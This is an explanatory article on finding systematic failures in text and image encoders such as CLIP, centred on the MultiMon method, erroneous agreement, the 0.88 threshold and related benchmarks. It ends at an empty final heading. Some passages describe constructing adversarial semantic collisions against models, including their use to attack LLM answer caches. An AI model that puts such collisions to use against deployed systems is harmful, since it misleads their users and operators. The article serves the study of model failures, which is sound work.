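# Finding systematic model failures by searching for inputs an encoder confuses

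## Encoders, similarity scores and what it means to confuse two inputs

An encoder is a model, or part of one, that turns an input such as a sentence or a photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. A system that takes the embedding as its input is called a downstream system. For example, a search engine can rank documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's embedding, and many image generators produce images from the embedding of a caption. If the encoder gives two sentences with different meanings nearly the same embedding, a downstream system has little information to tell them apart and may handle at least one of them wrongly.

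Since 2023, researchers have used this weakness to find faults. They compute embeddings for a large collection of texts or images, pick out pairs that have nearly identical embeddings but different meanings, and look for patterns among them. Each pair is an individual failure, and a pattern counts as a systematic failure if someone can describe it well enough to write new examples of it (e.g. "ignores the difference between few and many"). The search needs no labelled data or list of suspected weaknesses, which is much of its appeal, since testers tend to check for faults they already have in mind.

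### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ of $n$ numbers each, it is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}}$$

For example, if $a=(1,2,2)$ and $b=(2,1,2)$, their dot product is $2+2+4=8$ and each has length $\sqrt{9}=3$, so their cosine similarity is $8/9$, or about 0.89. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The scale differs between encoders, so 0.9 may indicate near-duplicates with one encoder and loosely related texts with another.

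### What CLIP's training does not require

Much of the work on confused inputs concerns CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe its training on 400 million images with captions from the internet. Each step takes a batch of 32,768 image–caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, about 1.07 billion scores in all. Only 32,768 of those scores belong to true pairs. Training adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the rest lower, which is why the method has the name contrastive training. For image $i$ the quantity to minimise is

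$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and caption $k$, and $\tau$ is a learned number that sets how sharply differences in score count. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the images.

Training with this formula pushes the encoder to register a word like "few" only when the same batch contains another caption that differs in that respect and in little else. In an example with invented scores, a photograph of a nearly empty bookshelf scores 0.30 with its own caption, "a shelf with few books", and 0.10 with every other caption in the batch. With $1/\tau$ at 100, the largest value the training allowed, the loss is about 0.00007, which leaves almost nothing to improve even if the encoder ignored "few". If the batch also contains "a shelf with many books" and that caption scores 0.30 too, the loss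 rises to $\log 2$, about 0.69, and training starts to push the two captions apart.

Such captions seldom appear in the same batch. In *SuperCLIP*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted word combinations in 10 million web captions. "Man" and "newspaper" occurred together in 333 captions, but only 6 of those also had a word for whether the man was real or a statue. "Bear" and "river" occurred together in 219, of which 2 also had a word for inside or outside. At a rate of 6 in 10 million, about one in 5,000 random batches of CLIP's size would contain two man-and-newspaper captions with the real-or-statue detail, and even then both might be about statues.

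A model can also score well on ordinary tests without these details. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, shuffled the words in the captions of two standard datasets and had models match them to images. Most models lost little accuracy. When the right caption depended on which adjective went with which noun, CLIP chose it 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They then trained CLIP further on "hard negatives", which included wrong captions made by swapping words in the right one, and its accuracy rose to 71%. The test makes its wrong captions in much the same way, so the gain is evidence that CLIP can learn the distinction when the loss depends on it, but not that it understands captions better in general. Poor matching also doesn't prove that the embeddings lack the information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words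 Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could recover which attribute went with which object from text embeddings alone or image embeddings alone, and attributes the failure to the alignment between the two.

The most direct test of the explanation comes from sound. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) trained an encoder that places audio clips and captions in one space. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions all named a vocal emotion or a sound such as laughter left its accuracy at recognising emotion in speech at 0.21. Training on 7,442 clips of actors speaking the same twelve sentences in different emotions raised it to 0.51. The captions in the larger set also mentioned ducks, trains and rain, so the encoder could tell them apart without using emotion. The words hardly varied in the smaller set, so it had to rely on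 tone of voice. Tonmoy then restructured the larger set so that its captions differed only in emotion, left the audio unchanged, and gained 8.9 points. This is one model in a different medium from CLIP's, but the experiment changes what distinguishes the captions while holding the recordings fixed, which the caption counts and the shuffled captions cannot do.

### One summary vector and many local ones

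CLIP's score compares a single vector for the image with a single vector for the caption. In the versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer, the image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and represents each square with a vector called a patch token. It adds one more vector, the [CLS] token (short for "class"), which gathers information from the whole picture. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, gives $24\times24=576$ patch tokens.

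For the image, the cosine similarity uses only the [CLS] token, after a final projection. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment*, point out that the contrastive loss therefore never uses the final patch tokens. The patches affect the result only through what the [CLS] token drew from them in earlier layers. For the text, the summary vector comes from the marker at the end of the caption.

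Downstream systems use different parts of the encoder's output. A program that searches images with CLIP uses the summary vector. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) explains that multimodal language models such as LLaVA, which take images as well as text, use all 576 patch tokens instead. Two photographs can therefore have almost identical [CLS] embeddings and still reach LLaVA as different inputs.

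### From agreement to error

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, introduced the reasoning behind the search and used the term "erroneous agreement" for what it finds. Suppose an image generator returns the same picture for "a shelf with few books" and "a shelf with many books". No picture is right for both, so at least one of the two outputs must be wrong. We can conclude this without having a correct picture for comparison or even looking at the generated one, though we can't tell from this reasoning which output is wrong.

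The argument requires the two inputs to call for incompatible outputs, not just to differ in meaning. "A cat" and "a black cat" differ in meaning, but a picture of a black cat satisfies both captions. The argument also assumes that the two inputs have identical embeddings. Generating pictures takes a lot of compute, so the search compares embeddings instead, and it finds pairs whose embeddings are only nearly equal. A downstream system may still be able to pick up the remaining difference. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which extended the idea to images, therefore concludes only that at least one image in such a pair is *likely* ambiguous in its encoding.

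A high score from the target encoder, the one under examination, is not enough to identify these pairs, because paraphrases should score high too. The test also needs a reference, which is a separate way to check whether the inputs really differ. In MultiMon, Tong and colleagues' system, the reference is a second text encoder. The following toy example uses invented scores and selects a pair if the target encoder gives it at least 0.90 and the reference gives it at most 0.70.

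| Caption pair | Target encoder | Reference | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog runs across a field" / "A dog is running through a field" | 0.97 | 0.95 | No: both scores are high |
| "A dog runs across a field" / "Two men repair a car" | 0.35 | 0.05 | No: both scores are low |
| "A shelf with few books" / "A shelf with many books" | 0.96 | 0.62 | Yes |

A confused pair shows up as a disagreement between the two scores. Ranking by the target score alone would have put the harmless paraphrase on top, and ranking by the reference score alone would have turned up the dog and the car, which the target encoder separates correctly. Nobody had to supply a right answer, but the test depends on the reference. If the reference had given the bookshelves 0.90, the test would have excluded that pair along with the paraphrase.

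Computer code allows a stricter test because it can be run. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) pairs each correct function with four copies that each contain one small bug, then checks whether the function an embedding model ranks first for a query passes its tests. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 ranked a failing function first for 628 queries, and in 624 of those cases it was a buggy copy of the right function. Because the benchmark deliberately includes these near-copies, the results don't give an error rate for ordinary code collections. They do show current encoders grouping texts by surface and topic even when a single changed detail decides whether the program works.

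### Too sensitive and too insensitive

Erroneous agreements are the opposite of ordinary adversarial examples, the better-known way to make a neural network fail. An adversarial example starts with an input the model gets right and alters it, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the output changes when it should not. In an erroneous agreement, the encoder fails to distinguish two inputs whose difference should matter.

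Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, put the two failures side by side. Write $D(x)$ for the model's decision on input $x$ and $o(x)$ for the judgement of an oracle, for instance a person. For an ordinary adversarial example $x^*$ made from $x$,

$$o(x^*)=o(x)\quad\text{but}\quad D(x^*)\neq D(x)$$

and for what they call an invariance-based one,

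$$o(x^*)\neq o(x)\quad\text{but}\quad D(x^*)=D(x)$$

Excessive invariance is their name for the underlying fault, an output that stays the same across changes that alter the right answer.

To demonstrate it, they built an image classifier that can run backwards, turning its final numbers into a picture. The classifier uses 1,000 of those numbers to choose among 1,000 categories and ignores the rest. They combined the 1,000 from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the classifier assigned it exactly the probabilities of the first. The classifier's error rate was close to that of standard networks of the time, and a gradient-based version of the attack produced the same failure in an ordinary network that cannot run backwards. Their explanation resembles the one for CLIP. The standard training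 loss falls as soon as some features predict the label, and it does not reward the network for representing every feature that bears on the label. A gradient-based study of medical images, *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025), likewise got vision transformers to produce very similar representations for very different images.

In a follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers were. Training that holds the output constant around each image also holds it constant for small changes that alter what the image shows.

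Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) applied the idea to text in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*. They define a semantic collision as a text that a model scores as similar to a given sentence even though the two are unrelated, and they describe it as the inverse of an adversarial example. They constructed collisions instead of searching for them. Their method treats each word position as a blend of all the words in the vocabulary, shifts the blends to raise the similarity score, replaces them with actual words, and repeats until the score stops rising. To keep the result unrelated to the sentence, they first removed the sentence's content words from the vocabulary, along with the 500 to 2,000 words that the model scored as most similar to the sentence.

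The results can be gibberish. For the question "Does cannabis oil cure cancer?" one collision reads "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince" (the filter missed "marijuana"). The model classified it as a paraphrase with at least 99% confidence. That model processes both texts together and never compares two embeddings, so the example shows excessive invariance but not a fault in an encoder. The dialogue experiments are more relevant here because the model embeds the conversation and each candidate reply separately. Unconstrained collisions ranked first among the candidate replies 99.8% of the time, and more fluent ones, generated with guidance from a language model, ranked first 86% of the time.

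Constructed collisions are of limited use for finding systematic failures because they require full access to the model's parameters and may work only on that model. None of the paraphrase collisions built against one pretrained model, BERT, worked on another, RoBERTa. A string of odd words that causes an error in one network is also little help in naming a category of mistakes, whereas two plain captions that differ in "few" and "many" readily suggest one. Tong and colleagues describe Song's work as the closest to their own and note that constructing collisions could replace their search of a corpus.

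Since then, researchers have extended the search from CLIP's text encoder to its image encoder, and have applied related comparisons to sentence embeddings and to the instructions people give language models. They have also continued to construct colliding inputs as attacks. Most recently, *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) uses collisions to attack caches that reuse a language model's stored answer when a new question's embedding is close enough to an old one's.

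## MultiMon: finding failure categories in the CLIP text encoder

MultiMon, short for "multimodal monitor", is Tong and colleagues' system for finding failures by searching for erroneous agreement. It targets CLIP's text encoder, which many image, video and 3D generators use to process prompts. The first step, scraping, collects caption pairs that CLIP confuses. In the second step, categorizing, a language model describes what those pairs have in common. In the last step, generating, a language model writes new pairs from each description. MultiMon produces a list of systematic failures in plain English, with new examples of each.

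### Scraping

Scraping starts from a corpus of sentences and considers every possible pair. Write $f$ for the target encoder and $g$ for the reference, here a compact text encoder called DistilRoBERTa. Among the pairs $(x,y)$ with

$$\cos(g(x),g(y))<0.7$$

Tong and colleagues rank pairs by $\cos(f(x),f(y))$ and keep the top 150. They deliberately set the limit of 0.7 low to exclude paraphrases, accepting that it also excludes many pairs with different meanings. Comparing embeddings instead of generated outputs saves a lot of time, since some of the generators they later tested took over a minute per output.

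The pseudocode in the paper's appendix omits the CLIP ranking, which the main text includes and the method needs. It loops over the pairs, keeps each one whose reference similarity is at or below the threshold, and passes the list to the language model. Two random captions usually describe unrelated scenes, like the dog and the car in the earlier toy example, so the printed loop would return most pairs in the corpus.

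Tong and colleagues used MS-COCO, a collection of captions people wrote for everyday photographs, and SNLI, a set of sentences for research on whether one statement follows from another. The 616,767 MS-COCO captions make $616{,}767\times616{,}766/2$, or about 190 billion, pairs. The search flagged 2,131,440 of them, roughly one in 89,000. From SNLI's 157,351 sentences, which make 12.4 billion pairs, it flagged 33,922, or one in 365,000. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the corpus size, a large corpus yields many examples of even a rare kind of confusion. It is hard to tell from these totals how often CLIP fails, because Tong and colleagues don't state the CLIP similarity threshold for flagging a pair.

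Only 150 pairs, 0.007% of the MS-COCO total, fit in the language model's prompt. The categories therefore come from the extreme end of the ranking and could miss a distinction that CLIP blurs slightly less, even if it accounts for thousands of flagged pairs.

### Categorizing and generating

For the categorizing step, Tong and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They told each model that an encoder treats the listed sentences as very similar even though they convey different concepts. They asked for as many general types of failure as it could find, each specific enough that someone could reliably produce more examples. The model was also to focus on differences that matter visually and to stick to the examples. Since the answers vary from run to run, they prompted each model three times and merged the lists. Under the instructions for their code, the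 user copies the scraped pairs from a file and pastes them into the prompt by hand.

The prompt presents every pair as a failure, so the language model's task is to name the kind of failure without checking whether there is one. If the reference model failed to filter out a harmless pair, the language model would probably assign it a category too.

To generate new pairs, they gave the language model one description at a time and asked for 41 pairs of inputs that such an encoder might confuse even though the two inputs call for different images. GPT-4 could write at most 41 pairs in one reply, so they asked twice and got 82 pairs per description.

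GPT-4 identified 14 systematic failures across the two corpora, Claude identified 11, and GPT-3.5 identified 8. The table lists all 14. The percentages are success rates, the share of newly written pairs to which CLIP gives a similarity above 0.88. Each column shows results for descriptions written by a different model, but GPT-4 wrote the new pairs in all three. A dash means the model did not list the failure. The examples with an asterisk are invented for illustration, and the others come from Tong and colleagues.

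| Systematic failure | Example pair | GPT-4 | Claude | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "A table set for dinner" / "A table not set for dinner"* | 100% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Temporal differences | "A couple getting married" / "A couple who are about to get married" | 96.2% | 98.7% | – |
| Quantifiers | "A bowl with many apples" / "A bowl with few apples" | 98.7% | 43.9% | – |
| Semantic roles (bag of words) | "A lion hunting a gazelle" / "A gazelle hunting a lion" | 91.5% | 98.6% | – |
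| Absence vs presence | "A sky with clouds" / "A sky without clouds" | 91.5% | 96.1% | – |
| Homonyms | "A crane lifting steel" / "A crane eating a fish"* | 1.2% | 47.9% | – |
| Subtle differences | "A curious cat" / "A scared cat" | 86.6% | 93.9% | 79.5% |
| Spatial relations | "A ball rolling in front of a child" / "A ball rolling behind a child" | 89.6% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| Attribute differences | "A red car" / "A blue car"* | 35.3% | – | 18.4% |
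| Near synonyms | "A man strolling" / "A man marching"* | 65.9% | – | 56.1% |
| Numerical differences | "A man juggling three balls" / "A man juggling five balls" | 72.0% | – | 68.5% |
| Action or state | "A plant growing in a pot" / "A plant wilting in a pot" | 41.5% | 59.8% | – |
| Subject identity | "A man in a white shirt …" / "A woman in a white shirt …" | 62.2% | 81.7% | 48.8% |
| Granularity (intensity) | "A light rain falling on the street" / "A heavy downpour on the street" | 62.5% | 64.6% | 42.3% |

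The categories found depended on the corpus as well as the language model. Only the MS-COCO pairs led to "temporal differences", and only the SNLI pairs led to "numerical differences".

The count of 14 failures is imprecise because "negation" and "absence vs presence" overlap, and "subtle differences" doesn't specify a difference. Some rows also group descriptions of different things. Claude's entry under "absence vs presence" is about missing details, such as whether a sentence mentions an audience. Its entry under "homonyms" is about metaphorical and abstract language, so its 47.9% on that row can't be compared with GPT-4's 1.2%. On the five failures that all three models listed, the average success rate was 80.2% with GPT-4's descriptions, 83.3% with Claude's and 69.5% with GPT-3.5's. Tong and colleagues write in their introduction that 12 of the 14 failures reach a success rate of 50%,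 but only 11 do in GPT-4's column.

### What the success rate measures

For the $k$ new pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ written from one description,

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\cos(f(x_i),f(y_i))>0.88\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula contains only $f$, the encoder under test. The reference plays no part at this stage. A high rate therefore means that the description reliably leads to pairs that CLIP places close together. It doesn't show that the two sentences differ in meaning, since paraphrases would pass too. Nor does it show that an image generator draws anything wrong. The link to actual errors runs through the threshold, which Tong and colleagues chose after people had compared generated images with their prompts.

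The success rate also depends heavily on which language model writes the pairs. Tong and colleagues gave GPT-4's descriptions of the first seven failures in the table to GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5, and had each write new pairs to test on the same encoder. For quantifiers, the success rate was 98.7% with GPT-4's pairs, 65.8% with Claude's and zero with GPT-3.5's. For temporal differences, the rates were 96.2%, 97.0% and 4.2%, in the same order. For homonyms, the rate was 1.2% with GPT-4's pairs and 51.1% with Claude's. Averaged over the seven failures, the rates were about 81% for GPT-4, 86% for Claude and 39% for GPT-3.5.

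A low rate may only mean that the language model wrote pairs that differ in more ways than the description called for. One of GPT-4's pairs for "action or state" contrasts a dog barking at the mailman with a dog sleeping on the porch. Those captions share little besides the dog, and pairs like that may partly explain why the category reached only 41.5%. The same problem is hard to avoid with homonyms, because the words around "crane" usually show which meaning is intended. Tong and colleagues conclude that their rates could be underestimates, because a better generator might follow the descriptions more faithfully. This seems right for the low rates, while the high ones are good evidence that CLIP embeds the paired captions close together, whichever model wrote them.

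### Running the search without the scraped pairs

GPT-4 might have drawn these failures from its training data, which could have included earlier research on the weaknesses of CLIP and similar encoders. To check, Tong and colleagues sent GPT-4 the categorizing request without any scraped pairs. It produced only 2 of the 14 failures, homonyms and subtle differences, and new pairs written from those two descriptions had an average success rate of 29.3%.

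The twelve missing categories are the stronger part of this result. They include negation, quantifiers and semantic roles, on which over 90% of GPT-4's new pairs passed when it had the scraped examples. The 29.3% is less impressive than it looks because it averages only two categories, homonyms (4.9%) and subtle differences (53.7%). It should be compared with the 43.9% that these two categories averaged with the scraped pairs, not with the 71% average across all 14. Homonyms did slightly better without the scraped pairs, but the difference is four successes against one, at 82 pairs per category.

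### Steering the search and changing the encoder

A general corpus may contain few sentences relevant to the application an evaluator cares about, so Tong and colleagues tried two ways of steering MultiMon toward a particular application. Their main example was self-driving cars.

One way is to filter the scraped pairs, keeping only those in which GPT-3.5 labeled the difference between the sentences as important for self-driving. From these pairs, GPT-4 described five systematic failures: negation, tense, quantity, spatial relationships and attributes of objects. Its description of the spatial failure, for example, contrasted a car following a truck closely with one following at a safe distance. The success rate averaged 87.5%. It was above 95% for four of the failures but only 41.0% for attributes, such as whether a pedestrian or a cyclist is crossing the street. GPT-3.5 also rated 98.5%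 of the new pairs as relevant, but because the same model had selected the scraped pairs, this figure is better evidence of consistency than of usefulness to an engineer.

The other way keeps the scraping and the 14 descriptions unchanged but adds a sentence to the generating prompt asking for examples about the chosen subject. For self-driving, this gave 74.6% success and 95.0% relevance. One pair contrasts an autonomous vehicle approaching a stop sign with one ignoring it. Some categories changed a lot, with "action or state" rising from 41.5% to 94.7% and "absence vs presence" falling from 91.5% to 51.2%. Long shared phrases like "autonomous vehicle" may explain some of the rise, because they make two captions more similar regardless of their other differences.

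This version also works for subjects that the corpus does not contain. Tong and colleagues tested it on Pokémon Go, a game that came out after both corpora, and obtained 66.9% success and 82.5% relevance. Relevance was poor for categories that fitted the game badly (34.2% for homonyms and 48.7% for semantic roles). But steering at this stage can only apply known failures to a new subject, so the method cannot find a confusion peculiar to Pokémon Go without sentences about the game to scrape.

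The three steps aren't specific to CLIP. Tong and colleagues repeated them with T5, a text encoder from Google that some image generators use instead, and found eight systematic failures with an average success rate of 77.3%. Negation, homonyms and semantic roles appeared again, along with new failures such as pronouns ("he" versus "they") and hypotheticals, where T5 gave similar embeddings to having a horse and to "If I had a horse". They describe "temporal differences" as unique to T5, although the CLIP list has an entry with the same name. The CLIP entry concerns past, present and future, while the T5 entry concerns the time of day. The 77.3% may not be comparable with CLIP's figures, because similarity scales differ between encoders and they don't report a new threshold for T5.

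### What hand-built tests had already found

Researchers knew about CLIP's trouble with word order before MultiMon. For *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), four experts wrote 400 test items by hand. Each item has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The model scores all four pairs of caption and image. It passes the item on the strictest measure, the group score, if both correct pairs score higher than both incorrect ones. Four of the 24 possible orderings of the scores meet this condition, so random scoring would pass 16.7% of items. People passed 85.5% and CLIP passed 8.0%.

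The score could be below chance because the text encoder confuses the captions. If it gave both captions nearly the same embedding, both would score higher with the same image, and the item would fail. The separate measures fit this explanation. CLIP picked the right image for both captions on 10.5% of items, and the right caption for both images on 30.8%. Chance is 25% for each.

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) judged that only 171 of Winoground's 400 items directly test whether a model can combine words into a meaning. Others depend on spotting something small or blurry, or on knowing that a polar bear is warm-blooded and a lizard is not. They also reworded the captions and found that the models' embeddings clearly separated the variants of one caption from those of the other, but supplying the variants did not improve the models' scores. Diwan, Berry and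 colleagues therefore suspect that the models fail mainly at combining text and image, not at representing the text.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger test, the Attribution, Relation and Order benchmark (ARO), with more than 50,000 cases. They took photographs already annotated with objects and relations, and swapped the terms to make wrong captions. On relations, where guessing gives 50%, CLIP chose the right caption for 56% of spatial phrases and 61% of verbs. However, swapping can produce implausible captions like "the grass is eating the horse". *SugarCrepe* (2023) reports that a model with no access to the image could pick out the right caption on such benchmarks and beat many models that had access to it. CLIP scored poorly even though implausible wording could give away the wrong caption, but this flaw casts doubt on the improvements reported for other models. When *SugarCrepe*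 replaced the implausible captions with natural ones, the gains from training on swapped captions were much smaller than earlier tests had suggested.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the word-order failure was known from ARO and that Allyson Ettinger had reported in 2020 that BERT, an earlier text encoder, handles negation poorly. They also cite user studies in which image generators got spatial relations wrong. MultiMon found these failures without anyone naming them in advance, which shows that its search can recover real weaknesses. It also found categories that ARO does not cover, such as tense, quantifiers and intensity. Winoground and ARO match captions with images, while MultiMon compares captions with each other, so its result for semantic roles is evidence about the text encoder on its own.

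Later tests confirm the table's top entry. *HANCLIP* (2026) contains multiple-choice questions with one right caption and three wrong ones for each image. A standard version of CLIP answered 69% correctly when the captions stated what the image includes, but 6.9% when they stated what it does not include. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy on negated attributes is about 100% minus its accuracy on plain ones. CLIP gets the negated version right on the items where it gets the plain version wrong, as expected if "not" has no effect on the score.

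Newer CLIP-style encoders do only slightly better on Winoground. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), the group score was 8.75% for CLIP, 10.75% for Google's SigLIP 2 and 13.25% for the largest SigLIP 2, all below chance. Some of the deficit may come from how the test uses the scores. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports substantially higher results when a model is credited for matching each group of images and captions as a whole. It puts the best earlier result at 58.75%, from GPT-4V with elaborate prompting.

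### What later work kept and changed

*Eyes Wide Shut?* applied the search to CLIP's image encoder, with another image encoder as the reference. It replaced the ranking with two fixed limits, a CLIP similarity above 0.95 and a reference similarity below 0.6. People wrote questions about the differences between the images, and GPT-4 named the patterns from those questions. Two of MultiMon's three developers later applied the comparison to instructions. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) used human judgements as the reference and looked for phrases that people expect to have different effects but that change a language model's behaviour in similar ways.

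The closest thing to a repair of MultiMon's success measure comes from Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* They start from an image and its true caption and have a language model alter the caption so that CLIP scores the false version higher. A new caption counts only if it passes four tests, and the success rate over $M$ captions is

$$R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}s^{c}_i\,s^{u}_i\,s^{d}_i\,s^{a}_i$$

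where each $s$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The term $s^c$ requires CLIP to score the altered caption above the true one for that image. For $s^u$, several models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another must all find that the altered caption does not follow from the original. The term $s^d$ limits the number of changed words to less than half the length of an average caption, and $s^a$ excludes captions that break set rules, for instance by simply adding "not".

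A paraphrase would fail on $s^u$ but count as a success under MultiMon's measure. Ahn and colleagues compared this filter with GPT-4's judgement on 1,000 samples, and the two agreed on over 93%. Ranking a false caption above a true one is also an error in itself, so no threshold like 0.88 is needed. However, every test needs an image with a true caption, which MultiMon does not require.

They also measured variety, because a language model that has found an edit that works tends to repeat it. In their experiments, an unchecked generator kept inserting a few words such as "man", "woman" and "vintage". They therefore recorded every word that the generator inserted or deleted and computed the entropy $H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of edits of type $j$. The entropy is low when a few edits dominate. MultiMon has no such measure, so 82 successes in a category could all be slight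 variations of one sentence.

Other researchers look for failures without comparing embeddings. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 758 objects with up to two of 437 attributes, had an image generator draw each combination 25 times, and used a multimodal language model to check the pictures. A combination counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of the checks came out right. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on over 247,000 of 439,467 combinations. Testing it took about 11 million generated images, whereas MultiMon's scraping step needs none. But checking images catches failures that comparing captions could miss, because a generator can be unable to draw an object even when the encoder doesn't confuse its caption with another. In *FailureAtlas*, 162 of the 758 objects failed with no attribute attached. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang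 and colleagues, 2026) also works from a model's outputs. It trains a second model to ask questions about images and adapt them to the answers it gets, until it finds the kinds of question that the model under test gets wrong.

Measuring how many failures a search misses requires test cases in which the failures are already known. *Symbal* (2026) provides them for a related problem, recurring errors in machine-written captions. Its benchmark has 420 datasets with annotated errors, and its search method correctly identified the errors in 63.8% of the datasets, nearly four times the rate of the closest alternative. Tong and colleagues had no list of known failures for CLIP, so they could count the failures that MultiMon found but could not estimate the share it missed.

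## From confused captions to wrong images, videos and 3D scenes

Captions with nearly equal embeddings don't always lead to wrong pictures, so Tong and colleagues ran caption pairs from MultiMon through image generators and compared the pictures with the captions by hand.

### Checking the pictures

They took 100 caption pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline. The baseline used the same categorizing and generating steps but started from random pairs of MS-COCO captions instead of pairs that CLIP confuses. Its pairs look plausible, but the two captions tend to differ more than those in MultiMon's pairs, as in "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall". For each pair, they picked one of four generators at random (Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 or XL, or Midjourney 5.1) and generated an image for each caption, 400 images in all.

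Two of the paper's authors labelled every image without knowing whether it came from MultiMon or the baseline. They saw one image at a time beside both captions and chose caption 1, caption 2 or neither. A pair counted as a failure if at least one of its images got the wrong caption or "neither". 80% of MultiMon's pairs failed, against 20.5% of the baseline's. The half point in 20.5% presumably comes from pooling the two authors' labels, which would make it 41 failures in 200 judgements.

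With 100 pairs in each group, sampling error is about 8 points either way for each figure, far too little to explain a 60-point gap. But each generator was tested on only about 25 of MultiMon's pairs, too few to rank the generators, and there are even fewer pairs for each of the 14 failure categories.

The 80% is a share of pairs, so if every failed pair contained exactly one wrong image, 40% of the images were wrong. The rule can also count a pair as failed when both pictures match their captions. Suppose a generator draws the same windmill for "a wind turbine at rest" and "a wind turbine in motion". Both captions fit a still picture, so the annotator has to guess. Both guesses would be right only a quarter of the time, so pairs like this would have a 75% failure rate even though every picture is correct. The annotators marked about 9% of MultiMon's prompts as visually identical, so clear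 cases of this kind were a small minority. Because guessing fails 75% of the time, 80% is also roughly what we would expect if the pictures usually didn't reflect the difference between the captions, as erroneous agreement predicts.

The comparison with the baseline is weaker evidence that CLIP is the cause. The two captions in a MultiMon pair often differ by a single word, and a small difference is harder for a generator to get right, whatever its encoder. Such small differences may also have let the annotators guess which system a pair came from. A better control would have used pairs of captions that differ just as little but that CLIP separates well.

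### Where the 0.88 threshold comes from

Tong and colleagues used the same labels to set the threshold for MultiMon's success rate. They grouped the pairs by CLIP similarity and plotted the share that failed in each interval. This share rose fairly steadily and jumped at 0.88, where about 65% of pairs failed. A "success" in MultiMon's results is therefore a pair whose similarity falls in a range where most pairs led to a labelling error.

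The exact position of the threshold is uncertain because the 200 pairs are spread over many intervals, with few in each. If 20 pairs fell near 0.88, for example, the 65% would have a sampling error of about 21 points either way. Tong and colleagues also warn that the threshold depends on the generator. They made a similar plot for DistilRoBERTa, the reference encoder, but set no reference threshold for newly written pairs because the annotators had judged most pairs visually different at every level of similarity.

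### Video and 3D

Video can show a confusion that would not be visible in a still image. Given "a wind turbine at rest", the video generator VideoFusion showed the turbine spinning. Shap-E, which turns text into 3D objects, produced a dining table with eight chairs instead of four. Tong and colleagues found such examples by running both captions of a pair and selecting one incorrect output. The examples show that these failures can occur in video and 3D systems, but not how often.

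### Generators with other encoders

Prompts from MultiMon also cause failures in generators that use encoders other than CLIP, which suggests that the fault does not lie only in CLIP's embeddings. Tong and colleagues report failures on 70.8% of the prompts they tried with DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 encoder, and 69.3% with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary one.

The inputs were examples of failure taken from the figures in the June 2023 version of their own paper. The test therefore measures how often known failures carry over to another system, not how often that system fails on ordinary prompts. It also has no comparison group of prompts that the CLIP-based generators handled correctly. Some inputs, such as "a slightly tall building" and "a plane flying below the sky", have no clear right answer.

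The percentages don't fit the list of inputs either. The appendix lists 27 prompts, so 18 failures would give 66.7% and 19 would give 70.4%. The 70.8% could be 17 out of 24, but 69.3% doesn't match any count out of 27 or fewer prompts. Tong and colleagues may have pooled several images or judgements per prompt. The safest reading of both results is about seven in ten on a very small, selected set.

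The two failures that the paper describes as unique to T5, confusing pronouns and confusing times of day, give more specific evidence about the encoder's role. In the examples shown, the T5-based DeepFloyd drew wrong images for prompts such as "they are changing tires" and "a playground full of kids in the evening", but the CLIP-based Stable Diffusion XL did not. If these captions were simply hard to draw, both generators should have made errors. This is the paper's most direct evidence linking a particular encoder's confusion to a particular generator's mistakes, although it rests on a handful of chosen images.

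### A shared encoder or shared gaps in the data

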